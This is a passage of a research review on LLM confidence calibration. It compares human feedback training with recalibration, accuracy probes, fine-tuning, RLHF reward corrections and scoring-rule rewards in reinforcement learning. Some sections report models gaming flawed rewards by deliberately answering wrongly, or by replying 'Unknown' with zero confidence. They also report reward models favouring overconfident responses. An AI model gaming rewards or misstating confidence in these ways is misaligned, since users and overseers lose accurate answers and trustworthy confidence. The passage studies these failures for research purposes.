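*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) points out that a fitted correction should hold for new questions of the same kind, but a change of subject can make it misleading. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether its own answers to mathematics questions were true, and fitted Platt scaling to the probability of "true". On three question sets the slopes were almost equal, at 0.53, 0.57 and 0.54, but the offsets were 0.48, −1.74 and 0.43. If these apply to log odds, as in the formula above, the correction would change a probability of 80% to about 77% on the first and third sets, but to 28% on the second. A correction fitted only on the first or third set would therefore leave the model badly overconfident on the second.

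A correction can even make calibration worse. When Zollo and colleagues fitted their agreement curve on one of two sets of mathematics questions and tested it on the other, average ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the uncorrected probabilities. The version with a trained predictor did slightly better than no correction, at 0.095.

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) argues that calibration error varies within a task, so it fits a separate Platt curve to each cluster of similar examples instead of a single curve to the whole task. Every cluster needs enough labeled examples, and examples from a new subject may not resemble any existing cluster.

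Training on more varied questions helps, but doesn't guarantee calibration on new kinds of question. Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, it was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On a task that asks for the last word of a passage, it gave low probabilities to almost everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Adding that task to the training data, along with arithmetic and programming, reduced the Brier score to 0.108. But on GSM8K, which was in neither training set, the classifier went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

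## Does feedback train models as it trains people?

Post-hoc recalibration does not change the model itself. To reduce overconfidence, psychologists have usually tried to change people themselves by giving them feedback. Fine-tuning can change a model in a similar way, either by training it to predict its own accuracy or by training it further on right answers.

Research on people distinguishes two kinds of feedback, and a person can get either one without the other. Outcome feedback shows a person the right answers. Calibration feedback compares her confidence with her accuracy over many answers, for example by telling her she was right on 72% of the questions where she was 90% sure.

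### How quickly do people learn?

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, ran two experiments on intensive training. In the first, participants completed 11 sessions, each with 200 probability assessments followed by detailed feedback. Their calibration improved considerably, but the first round of feedback produced almost all of the improvement. A second experiment with only three sessions gave the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

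The researchers never told participants the right answers to the general-knowledge questions, so the participants can't have improved by learning facts. They improved quickly, which suggests that they made a simple adjustment. Someone who hears that she is right 72% of the time when she says she is 90% sure can lower her stated confidence at once, without getting any better at noticing which answers are wrong.

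A follow-up study fits this explanation. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the trained participants three months to a year after their training, and compared them with 12 untrained people and eight researchers, themselves included, who had read the literature on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 two-option questions, such as which of two cities has more people, and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%.

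| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Mean squared calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Share of answers given with 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

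The trained group's squared calibration error (the reliability term of the Brier score) was less than half the untrained group's, which suggests that some of the benefit lasted for months. The eight researchers had overcorrected and were all underconfident.

The last row compares the easier half of the questions with the harder half. It divides the change in mean confidence by the change in accuracy, so a perfectly sensitive person would score 1. Across all participants, accuracy was about 24 points lower on the harder half. At the trained group's ratio of 0.30, confidence would fall by only about 7 points. The trained group did no better than the untrained group on this measure, so the training seems to have lowered confidence without making it follow difficulty more closely.

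Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the test's difficulty could also explain the trained group's better calibration. People who adjust their confidence too little for difficulty are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, and somewhere in between the errors cancel. For the trained group, the errors canceled on tests where they got about 63% of the answers right, and both the training and the new test were about that hard. An easier test might have removed their advantage. The groups were also not random samples from the same population, since the untrained participants had answered a job advertisement.

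### Does the kind of feedback matter?

Calibration feedback has the more consistent record. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared outcome feedback with three kinds of performance feedback. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before the last three. Calibration feedback improved participants' calibration and reduced their tendency to give probabilities that were too high.

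Stone and Opel (2000) separated calibration from discrimination in a task using slides of artworks. Feedback on participants' own performance reduced overconfidence, while teaching them about the subject improved discrimination. This makes sense, since learning that they are 15 points too confident doesn't help people identify their wrong answers the way knowing more about painting does.

The evidence on outcome feedback is mixed. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) cites several earlier studies in which it improved calibration, though in one of them adding calibration feedback brought no further benefit. In other studies, outcome feedback turned overconfidence into underconfidence, or increased overconfidence through hindsight bias, in which people who have just learned an answer tend to feel that they knew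 it all along. Calibration feedback has also failed in some studies, including one from 2023.

Weather forecasters are the usual example of what regular feedback can achieve. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1981), a review of research up to 1980, concluded that forecasters with several years of experience were quite well calibrated. It found that most other people were poorly calibrated and that training helped them only to a limited extent. Forecasters soon find out whether it rained. Kelly and Mandel point out that experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors, who are also well calibrated, get timely feedback too.

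This is weaker evidence than a training experiment because forecasters also choose their profession, have professional training and make the same kind of judgement every day. Even experiments in working forecast offices start with people who already have this background. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973), for example, describes three experiments at four offices of the US National Weather Service. Forecasters also did well at giving ranges for temperatures, but the 1981 review did not establish whether training, experience, special instructions or the task itself was responsible.

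### Later tests of training

The Good Judgment Project tested training on a much larger scale, in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events over months. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) argues that many earlier studies relied on poorly motivated students and single sessions, which left little chance for people to learn or for researchers to see whether gains lasted. It reports that, over four years of tournaments, a training module of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group.

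That result is good evidence for training but little evidence about calibration feedback. The module taught several techniques, such as starting from how often similar events have happened, and Chang and colleagues could not tell which ones helped. Better Brier scores can also come from better discrimination. Mellers and others (2014) reported that training improved both calibration and discrimination in the first two years of the project. Kelly and Mandel cite a later study by Moore and others (2017) in which training that included calibration feedback was associated with better calibration, mainly because overconfidence fell.

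Kelly and Mandel's own experiment shows why the starting point matters. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. The course gave outcome and calibration feedback on six practice tests and taught several techniques for judging uncertainty. The tests before and after the course used two tasks about city populations. In one, the analysts judged statements true or false and gave their confidence. In the other, they gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the right figure.

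The ranges were far too narrow before the course, and afterwards the analysts were much better calibrated on this task. They were already underconfident on the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more so. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, so their confidence must have fallen by more than 4 points. Analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other (r = −0.06).

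Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence and did not make the analysts better at monitoring what they knew. The study had no control group, so practice could explain some of the change, but it is harder to see why practice alone would improve calibration on one task and worsen it on the other. If they had used only the ranges, the course would have looked very effective.

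### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A model can receive feedback on its own record much more directly than a person can. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) gave this kind of feedback to ten small open models from several companies, including base and instruct models, in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*.

They first gave each model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it put on the right option, which they call its accuracy on that question. They then showed it each question again and asked it to estimate, before answering, its chance of being right. They trained adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's frozen weights, and a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the model's final hidden state into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error between this number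 and the recorded accuracy.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), MedMCQA and a set of generated arithmetic problems. Two of these had both four-option and ten-option versions, making five sets in all. Yax and colleagues kept whole topics out of the training data, so a model might be tested on ophthalmology after training on other medical questions. They trained each model on one set at a time, for roughly 80,000 to 100,000 steps, and repeated every run five times.

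Before training, the percentages the models gave had almost no correlation with their accuracy (r = 0.04). After training, the probe's predictions on the held-out topics had a correlation of 0.73, and every model improved on every set.

Some of the gain may come from changing the measure, since the first figure comes from written percentages and the second from a probe. Yax and colleagues had no better baseline, because an untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers. Correlation also doesn't measure calibration, since halving every prediction would leave r at 0.73 but make the model badly underconfident.

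### What does the trained confidence follow?

The more important finding concerns what the predictions were based on. Yax and colleagues compared them with the model's accuracy and also with its output consistency, which measures how concentrated its answer probabilities are. For M options with probabilities p_j,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j$$

Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. It doesn't depend on which option is right. Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the 97% option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

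On held-out medical topics, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, although its accuracy was close to zero on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong answer. The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

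Averaged over the ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on the medical and MMLU-Pro sets, and 0.27 higher on arithmetic. Yax and colleagues attribute this to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training data included both harder multiplication and easy addition. The held-out medical topic, ophthalmology, has less in common with the rest of medicine.

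They tested this explanation by giving the arithmetic-trained models questions from the other sets. The models' predictions had followed accuracy on arithmetic, but on these questions they followed consistency. Across 38,581 individual test questions, predictions also moved from accuracy toward consistency as the distance to the nearest training questions increased (r = 0.49).

Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy, because a competent model usually concentrates its probability on right answers, but consistency can't reveal confident errors. Suppose a model gives each of a set of answers 97% probability, and 80% of them are right. A predictor that uses only consistency does best by predicting about 78% for all of them, including the 20% that are wrong. If only half of such answers are right in a new subject, it will still predict 78%. Kadavath and colleagues' classifier had similar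 trouble outside the subjects it was trained on.

Consistency also emerged earlier in training than the ability to predict accuracy on familiar questions. When Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle of the network, its predictions still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy, so the probe was not simply reading the answer probabilities from the last layer, where they are easiest to find.

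Anyone with access to the answer probabilities can calculate consistency directly, without training. Training adds most on subjects like those in the training data, where the model has in effect learned how often it answers correctly. However, the adapted model can no longer answer questions, so a user would need the original model for the answer and the adapted one for the confidence estimate. Yax and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning, so it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for longer answers.

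### Fine-tuning on right answers

The other approach trains the model on the right answers, without any mention of confidence. Xiao and colleagues call their version calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT). It is ordinary SFT applied at an unusual stage, after preference fine-tuning. The model is trained on multiple-choice questions to minimise the negative log probability of the right letter.

The paper attributes the benefit to the model learning knowledge of the subject, which counteracts preference collapse, but an appendix says the model learns "patterns rather than knowledge". The second explanation fits the results better, since accuracy on similar questions rose by only 1 to 4 points.

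The loss itself gives a simpler reason to expect better calibration. Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability p. Training raises that choice's logit in proportion to 1 − p if the choice is right, and lowers it in proportion to p if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer therefore moves the logit nine times as far as a right one, and the changes balance only when nine answers in ten are right, so feedback on individual answers also trains calibration. Xie, Liu and Yao's comparison of SFT with GRPO and DPO supports this explanation.

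Xiao and colleagues trained four models for five passes through 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA (elementary science questions). They then tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same mixture and on 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in training. They compared CFT with temperature scaling and with label smoothing, which trains the model to give the right option a probability slightly below 100%. The figures are confidence ECE, and the last column shows a regularised version of CFT (RCFT).

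| Model and test | Original | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, same mixture | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.190 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna-7B, same mixture | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.122 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Olmo 2-7B, same mixture | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B, same mixture | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.187 | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, new set | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.101 | 0.069 | 0.081 |
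| Vicuna-7B, new set | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.082 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| Olmo 2-7B, new set | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.078 |
| Mistral-7B, new set | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.112 | 0.042 | 0.073 |

Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy, so the next table has one column for the original model with or without it.

| Model and test | Original or temperature scaling | Label smoothing | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
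| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, same mixture | 62.3% | 63.7% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B, same mixture | 43.4% | 45.2% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| Olmo 2-7B, same mixture | 62.1% | 68.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B, same mixture | 63.3% | 64.8% | 65.1% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, new set | 78.1% | 71.2% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| Vicuna-7B, new set | 52.3% | 57.7% | 61.7% | 60.4% |
| Olmo 2-7B, new set | 66.4% | 64.3% | 70.9% | 71.0% |
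| Mistral-7B, new set | 75.7% | 70.0% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

CFT reduced ECE and raised accuracy in all eight rows. On the same mixture of questions, its confidence ECE was the lowest for every model. On the new set, temperature scaling beat CFT for Vicuna and matched it for Tulu.

CFT does less well on other measures of the error. On the same mixture, temperature scaling had a lower classwise ECE than CFT for all four models (0.034 to 0.049, compared with 0.058 to 0.080). It seems to have corrected the probabilities of the less likely options better. On the new set, CFT had the lower classwise ECE for three models and was almost level with temperature scaling for Vicuna.

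The results also depend on the number of bins. When Xiao and colleagues used 14 bins instead of ten, CFT had the lower confidence ECE in five of the eight comparisons, down from six, and temperature scaling now did better for Olmo 2 on both tests. For Olmo 2 on the new set, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.116 with ten bins and 0.027 with 14. A difference that large makes any ranking for this model doubtful.

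The baselines may also have been weak. When Jin and colleagues fitted a temperature for the same Tulu model on questions similar to the test questions, its ECE fell to 0.022, about the same as with CFT and far below the 0.113 in the table. The test questions were not identical, but the gap suggests that a well-fitted temperature can do as well as CFT on familiar questions. The poor results of label smoothing are also surprising, because without smoothing the training would be the same as CFT, and smoothing should lower confidence further. The difference may come from how Xiao and colleagues set up that baseline.

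Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna, one of the four models, as an RLHF model, but their appendix describes it as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations shared by users. That is supervised fine-tuning, so the overconfidence that CFT reduced in Vicuna probably didn't come from preference fine-tuning.

### Is there a limit to accuracy with good calibration?

To raise accuracy, RCFT trains the model to predict the text of each question as well as its answer. Xiao and colleagues expected this to damage calibration and developed a theory of when it does.

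They define a target model as the most accurate model whose ECE is zero, and treat its accuracy as a threshold. A model below the threshold, in what they call the calibratable regime, can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy, but a model above it, in the non-calibratable regime, can't. They also prove that for any given accuracy there is a model whose classwise ECE is at most twice the distance to the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, for example, there are models with 50% and 70% accuracy whose classwise ECE is at most 0.20.

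The threshold follows from the definition, so it doesn't explain why more accurate models should be miscalibrated. In principle, they needn't be, since using a model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer always brings confidence ECE to zero. If the network could represent that correction, the corrected model would be perfectly calibrated and equally accurate, so the threshold would have to be at least as high as that accuracy. The two regimes can therefore only describe what a given network can reach with a given training method, and Xiao and colleagues leave open how to find the threshold for a real model.

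To limit the damage, RCFT adds a calibration term to the loss. Its form comes from the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating something unobserved and fitting a model to the estimate. Here the unobserved quantity is the probability that each answer should have:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its first choice.
2. Calculate the model's accuracy in each bin.
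3. Give every question a target distribution in which the model's first choice has the accuracy of its bin, and the other options share the rest in their existing order.
4. Train the model to reduce the ordinary loss plus λ times the squared difference between its probabilities and the targets, then sort the questions again.

If a model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 90 to 100% confidence, the procedure sets 70% as the target confidence for its first choice on each of those questions. This is very close to what Lichtenstein and Fischhoff told their participants. Xiao and colleagues can show convergence only when questions have two options, the calibration term is logarithmic and the procedure adjusts the probabilities directly. None of these conditions holds in their experiments.

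The calibration term did little good. At λ = 1, the setting used for RCFT, it reduced Vicuna's ECE from 0.122 to 0.047 but changed the other three models' ECE by less than 0.002. It also lowered accuracy for all four models, by 3 to 23 points. At λ = 0.4, every model had a higher ECE than it did without the term. The results don't include the obvious alternative of dropping the term and fitting a temperature afterwards.

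The gains in accuracy are also hard to interpret. After training on only 3,000 questions, accuracy on the same mixture rose by 17 to 23 points, but on the new set RCFT was at most about a point more accurate than CFT. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gains to knowledge learned from the questions. But knowledge of science and medicine should have helped at least somewhat with the new set's school science questions, so the gains may depend on something specific to the mixture, such as overlap between the training and test questions.

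### Does the repair undo the preference training?

Fine-tuning on exam questions could make a model worse at the conversations that preference fine-tuning prepared it for. Xiao and colleagues tested for this by having GPT-4 choose between responses from the repaired and original models. After CFT, the model won 52% of the comparisons for Tulu, 46% for Vicuna, 62% for Olmo 2 and 47% for Mistral. After RCFT, it won between 46% and 50%. Each repaired model's win rate against a fixed GPT-4 or GPT-4o baseline was within 2 points of the original model's.

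So neither method harmed response quality much, at least as judged by another language model. These tests did not measure calibration in the responses. Xiao and colleagues train and test the probability of a single letter in CFT, and they leave free-text answers to future work. The new set also uses four lettered options, so it tests transfer to new questions in a familiar format. The experiment doesn't show that a repaired model would state its confidence more accurately in a conversation.

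### How far does the comparison with people go?

Post-hoc recalibration is the closest match to what people learn from calibration feedback. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants made most of their gains from a single summary of 200 answers, and a developer can fit a temperature from a similar amount of data. Both corrections mainly shift confidence in one direction, and both can fail on a test of different difficulty. The analysts who became more underconfident on true-or-false questions had the same problem as a model with a temperature fitted on harder questions.

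Yax and colleagues' models also resemble people in that what they learned about their own record applied mainly to familiar subjects. But the models needed tens of thousands of examples and learned to predict accuracy on familiar questions only late in training, whereas people gained little after the first round. Yax and colleagues suggest that human confidence may also depend on consistency, citing work on perception in which people were more confident in answers they would give more consistently.

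The comparison between people and models is weakest for outcome feedback, which gives only the correct answer. A person who learns that her answer was wrong has to remember how sure she was, avoid thinking that she knew it all along, and work out how much to adjust her confidence. Training with logarithmic loss adjusts a model's probabilities automatically, in proportion to the error, so the model can become better calibrated from this feedback alone.

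People can also change their confidence without changing their answers, but in a model the same probabilities determine both. When Xiao and colleagues trained models on the calibration term alone, the models became calibrated by losing their knowledge of the answers. ECE fell to between 0.0002 and 0.013, but accuracy fell to between 23% and 28%, about the same as guessing among four options.

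## Can reinforcement learning reward accurate confidence?

Fine-tuning on right answers calibrates answer probabilities, but it doesn't train the confidence a model states. Reinforcement learning can train this stated confidence because it can reward any text a model writes, including a number. The confidence the model learns to state depends on how that number affects the reward.

### Correcting the reward in RLHF

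Reward models tend to score responses higher when they state high confidence, even if the responses are poor. Leng and colleagues found this bias and tried two ways of correcting it within RLHF, neither of which requires known correct answers.

Their first method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. It starts from existing preference pairs and, as in their test for the bias, makes a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each response. The reward model R then learns to minimise

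$$-\ln\sigma\big(R(\text{chosen, high}) - R(\text{chosen, low})\big) - \ln\sigma\big(R(\text{rejected, low}) - R(\text{rejected, high})\big)$$

The first term trains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on the response that raters chose, and the second trains it to score low confidence above high confidence on the one they rejected. PPO then runs as usual with the new reward model.

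The second method, PPO-C, keeps the old reward model and changes how PPO uses it. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward r̂ for the remaining text, and compares r̂ with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. With stated confidence s between 0 and 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If the running average is 1.0, a response scored 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 with 90% confidence and 1.1 with 10%. A response scored 0.5 gets 0.1 with 90% confidence and 0.9 with 10%.

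The reward is linear in s, like the absolute-difference penalty that encourages overconfidence, so the best report is always 0 or 100% and the reward is not a proper scoring rule. Even when a response is expected to be only slightly better than average, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% confidence. PPO-M's loss also compares only high scores with low ones, so it does not require answers given with 70% confidence to be right 70% of the time.

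The table shows Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B with direct answers, averaged over six question sets. The model in the second row was trained on prompts that included a request for confidence, but with the ordinary reward model.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.411 | 0.545 | 54.1% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.459 | 0.506 | 53.8% |
| PPO-M | 0.375 | 0.556 | 54.4% |
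| PPO-C | 0.334 | 0.542 | 53.6% |

Asking for confidence while using the biased reward model made calibration worse, and both corrections made it better than plain PPO. But the models' ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones stayed close to chance. PPO-C lowered mean confidence from about 95% to 87%, and subtracting 8 points from every confidence score after plain PPO would have reduced ECE by about as much. For Mistral-7B, PPO-M reduced average ECE from 0.401 to 0.328, but AUROC also fell, from 0.540 to 0.516. These averages don't support Leng and colleagues' claim that both methods consistently raise AUROC.

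Their calibrated version of DPO (CDPO) did better. It adds the two comparisons from PPO-M to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$-\ln\sigma(r_{c} - r_{r}) - w\left[\ln\sigma(r_{c,\text{high}} - r_{c,\text{low}}) + \ln\sigma(r_{r,\text{low}} - r_{r,\text{high}})\right]$$

Here c and r are the chosen and rejected responses, and w is a weight. Each reward is DPO's implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model.

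Leng and colleagues applied CDPO to a Mistral-7B model already trained with DPO. With direct answers, average ECE fell from 0.395 to 0.264 and AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.609. Further training with ordinary DPO on the same new pairs brought ECE to 0.325, about half of CDPO's improvement, but left AUROC at 0.541. The confidence comparisons therefore seem to have improved discrimination. On SciQ, however, CDPO raised ECE slightly, from 0.085 to 0.097.

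None of the three methods did much harm to the models' scores on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, and CDPO raised both scores.

### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

RLVR has an answer key, so its reward could depend on how well the model's confidence matches its correctness. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of confidence. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer gets the same reward at 10% confidence as at 100%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this reward optimises accuracy and is not a proper scoring rule, so one should expect overconfidence.

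Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the missing comparison. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes an answer and a confidence q. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

This is the usual reward minus the Brier penalty. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

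$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the expected reward is highest when the model states its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper scoring rule preserves that second incentive. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier penalty, the expected reward for an honest answer is

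$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At p = 0.6, the expected reward is −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, because the stated confidence is exactly right. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing task. They gave the model up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and asked it to predict the next one. It could also answer "−1", which was never right. The model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The one trained with the log score learned to answer "−1" with zero confidence nearly every time, which gave it a perfect ECE of 0 but also an accuracy of 0.

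### Results on familiar and new questions

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two of the paragraphs supplied with it. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, which gave the model good reason to be unsure. The RLCR model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence score.

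They compared it with an RLVR model that they asked for its confidence only after training. They also tried four other ways of estimating confidence in the RLVR model's answers: two fine-tuned copies of the 7B model that predicted whether each answer was right, a linear probe on the RLVR model's hidden states, and the average probability of the answer's tokens. The new questions came from six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

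| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | New sets accuracy | New sets ECE | New sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, classifier with log loss | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR, classifier with Brier loss | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
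| RLVR, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLVR lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but raised it from 0.40 to 0.46 on the new sets. Adding accuracy to ECE suggests that mean confidence rose from about 93% to almost 100% in both cases. ECE moved in different directions because accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, far more than confidence did, but barely changed on the new sets.

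RLCR was almost as accurate as RLVR on HotpotQA and much better calibrated. The classifiers came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, but they required running a second large model and were less useful on new questions. Answer probability had the best AUROC on HotpotQA despite its high ECE. Platt scaling, which the comparison doesn't include, might have corrected much of that error with little computation. Recalibration could not have closed the AUROC gap on the new datasets, where answer probability scored 0.60 and RLCR 0.68.

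An average error of 21 points on new questions is still large. Damani and colleagues also added up the RLCR model's confidence in different answers to the same question. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded 100% on other datasets, so the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

The reward improves calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty does. The RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 without the analysis. Prompting the RLVR model to write the analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

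A second experiment used mathematics for training. RLVR again reduced ECE on the training subject (from 0.39 to 0.26) and increased it elsewhere (from 0.45 to 0.49). RLCR and the classifiers both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, but the classifiers had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

Adding a short SFT stage on 500 written analyses before RLCR raised AUROC to 0.78 but reduced accuracy on other subjects from 51% to 44%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Most of the loss came from this formatting error, since adding a warning about it to the prompt brought accuracy back to 50%.

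RLCR also worked on two models that had already been post-trained. For the instruct version of Olmo 2-7B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 after RLVR and 0.09 after RLCR. The improvement was smaller for Qwen3-8B, which had an ECE of 0.36 after RLVR and 0.23 after RLCR.

### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid the failure of the log version. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward is p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q). For honesty to be best, its slope must be zero at q = p:

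$$p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0$$

An honest model's expected reward is then p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). Its derivative with respect to p is f(p) − g(p), by the condition above. Better answers therefore get a higher expected reward only if, at the same confidence, a right answer is rewarded at least as much as a wrong one. Since f should rise with confidence and g should fall, checking this near zero confidence is enough.

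RLCR only just passes this test, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the Brier penalty counts double, a right answer with zero confidence earns −1, while a wrong one still earns 0. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. With the log score, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

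Tan, Lin and colleagues also connect these rewards to an exam design from Kalai and others. The exam gives 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a blank, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering raises a candidate's expected score only when her chance of being right exceeds t. If the examiner draws t at random with density 2(1 − t), and the candidate answers whenever her stated confidence q exceeds t, her average score is 1 − (1 − q)² when her answer is right and −q² when it is wrong, which are exactly RLCR's rewards.

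The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards. The table gives its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
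| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this, because giving up raises the expected reward only when the model is likely to fail. Late in training, some responses were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. The small log term is harmless in practice because it breaks the rule only when confidence is below about 0.5%.

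A flawed reward does more damage on some questions than on others. On DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, both the doubled Brier penalty and the full log score reduced accuracy to almost zero. On ordinary HotpotQA, with all the paragraphs present, neither lowered accuracy by much more than a percentage point. The damage probably depends on the model too. When Damani and colleagues trained their 7B model with the log score on HotpotQA with paragraphs missing, it still had an accuracy of 59.5%.

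Rewards that pass the test can still lead to different results, because they differ in how heavily they penalise overstated and understated confidence. RLCR's penalty of (q − p)² treats the two alike. Tan, Lin and colleagues designed rewards that penalise one less than the other, and models trained with rewards that were milder on overstatement generally ended up more overconfident.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The reward with the harshest penalty for overconfidence reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, although in theory the model had no reason to answer wrongly.

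### When the training algorithm distorts the reward

A proper scoring rule can also fail because of how training uses it. GRPO compares the responses to one prompt and usually divides the differences in reward by the standard deviation of rewards within the group, which can reward overconfidence.

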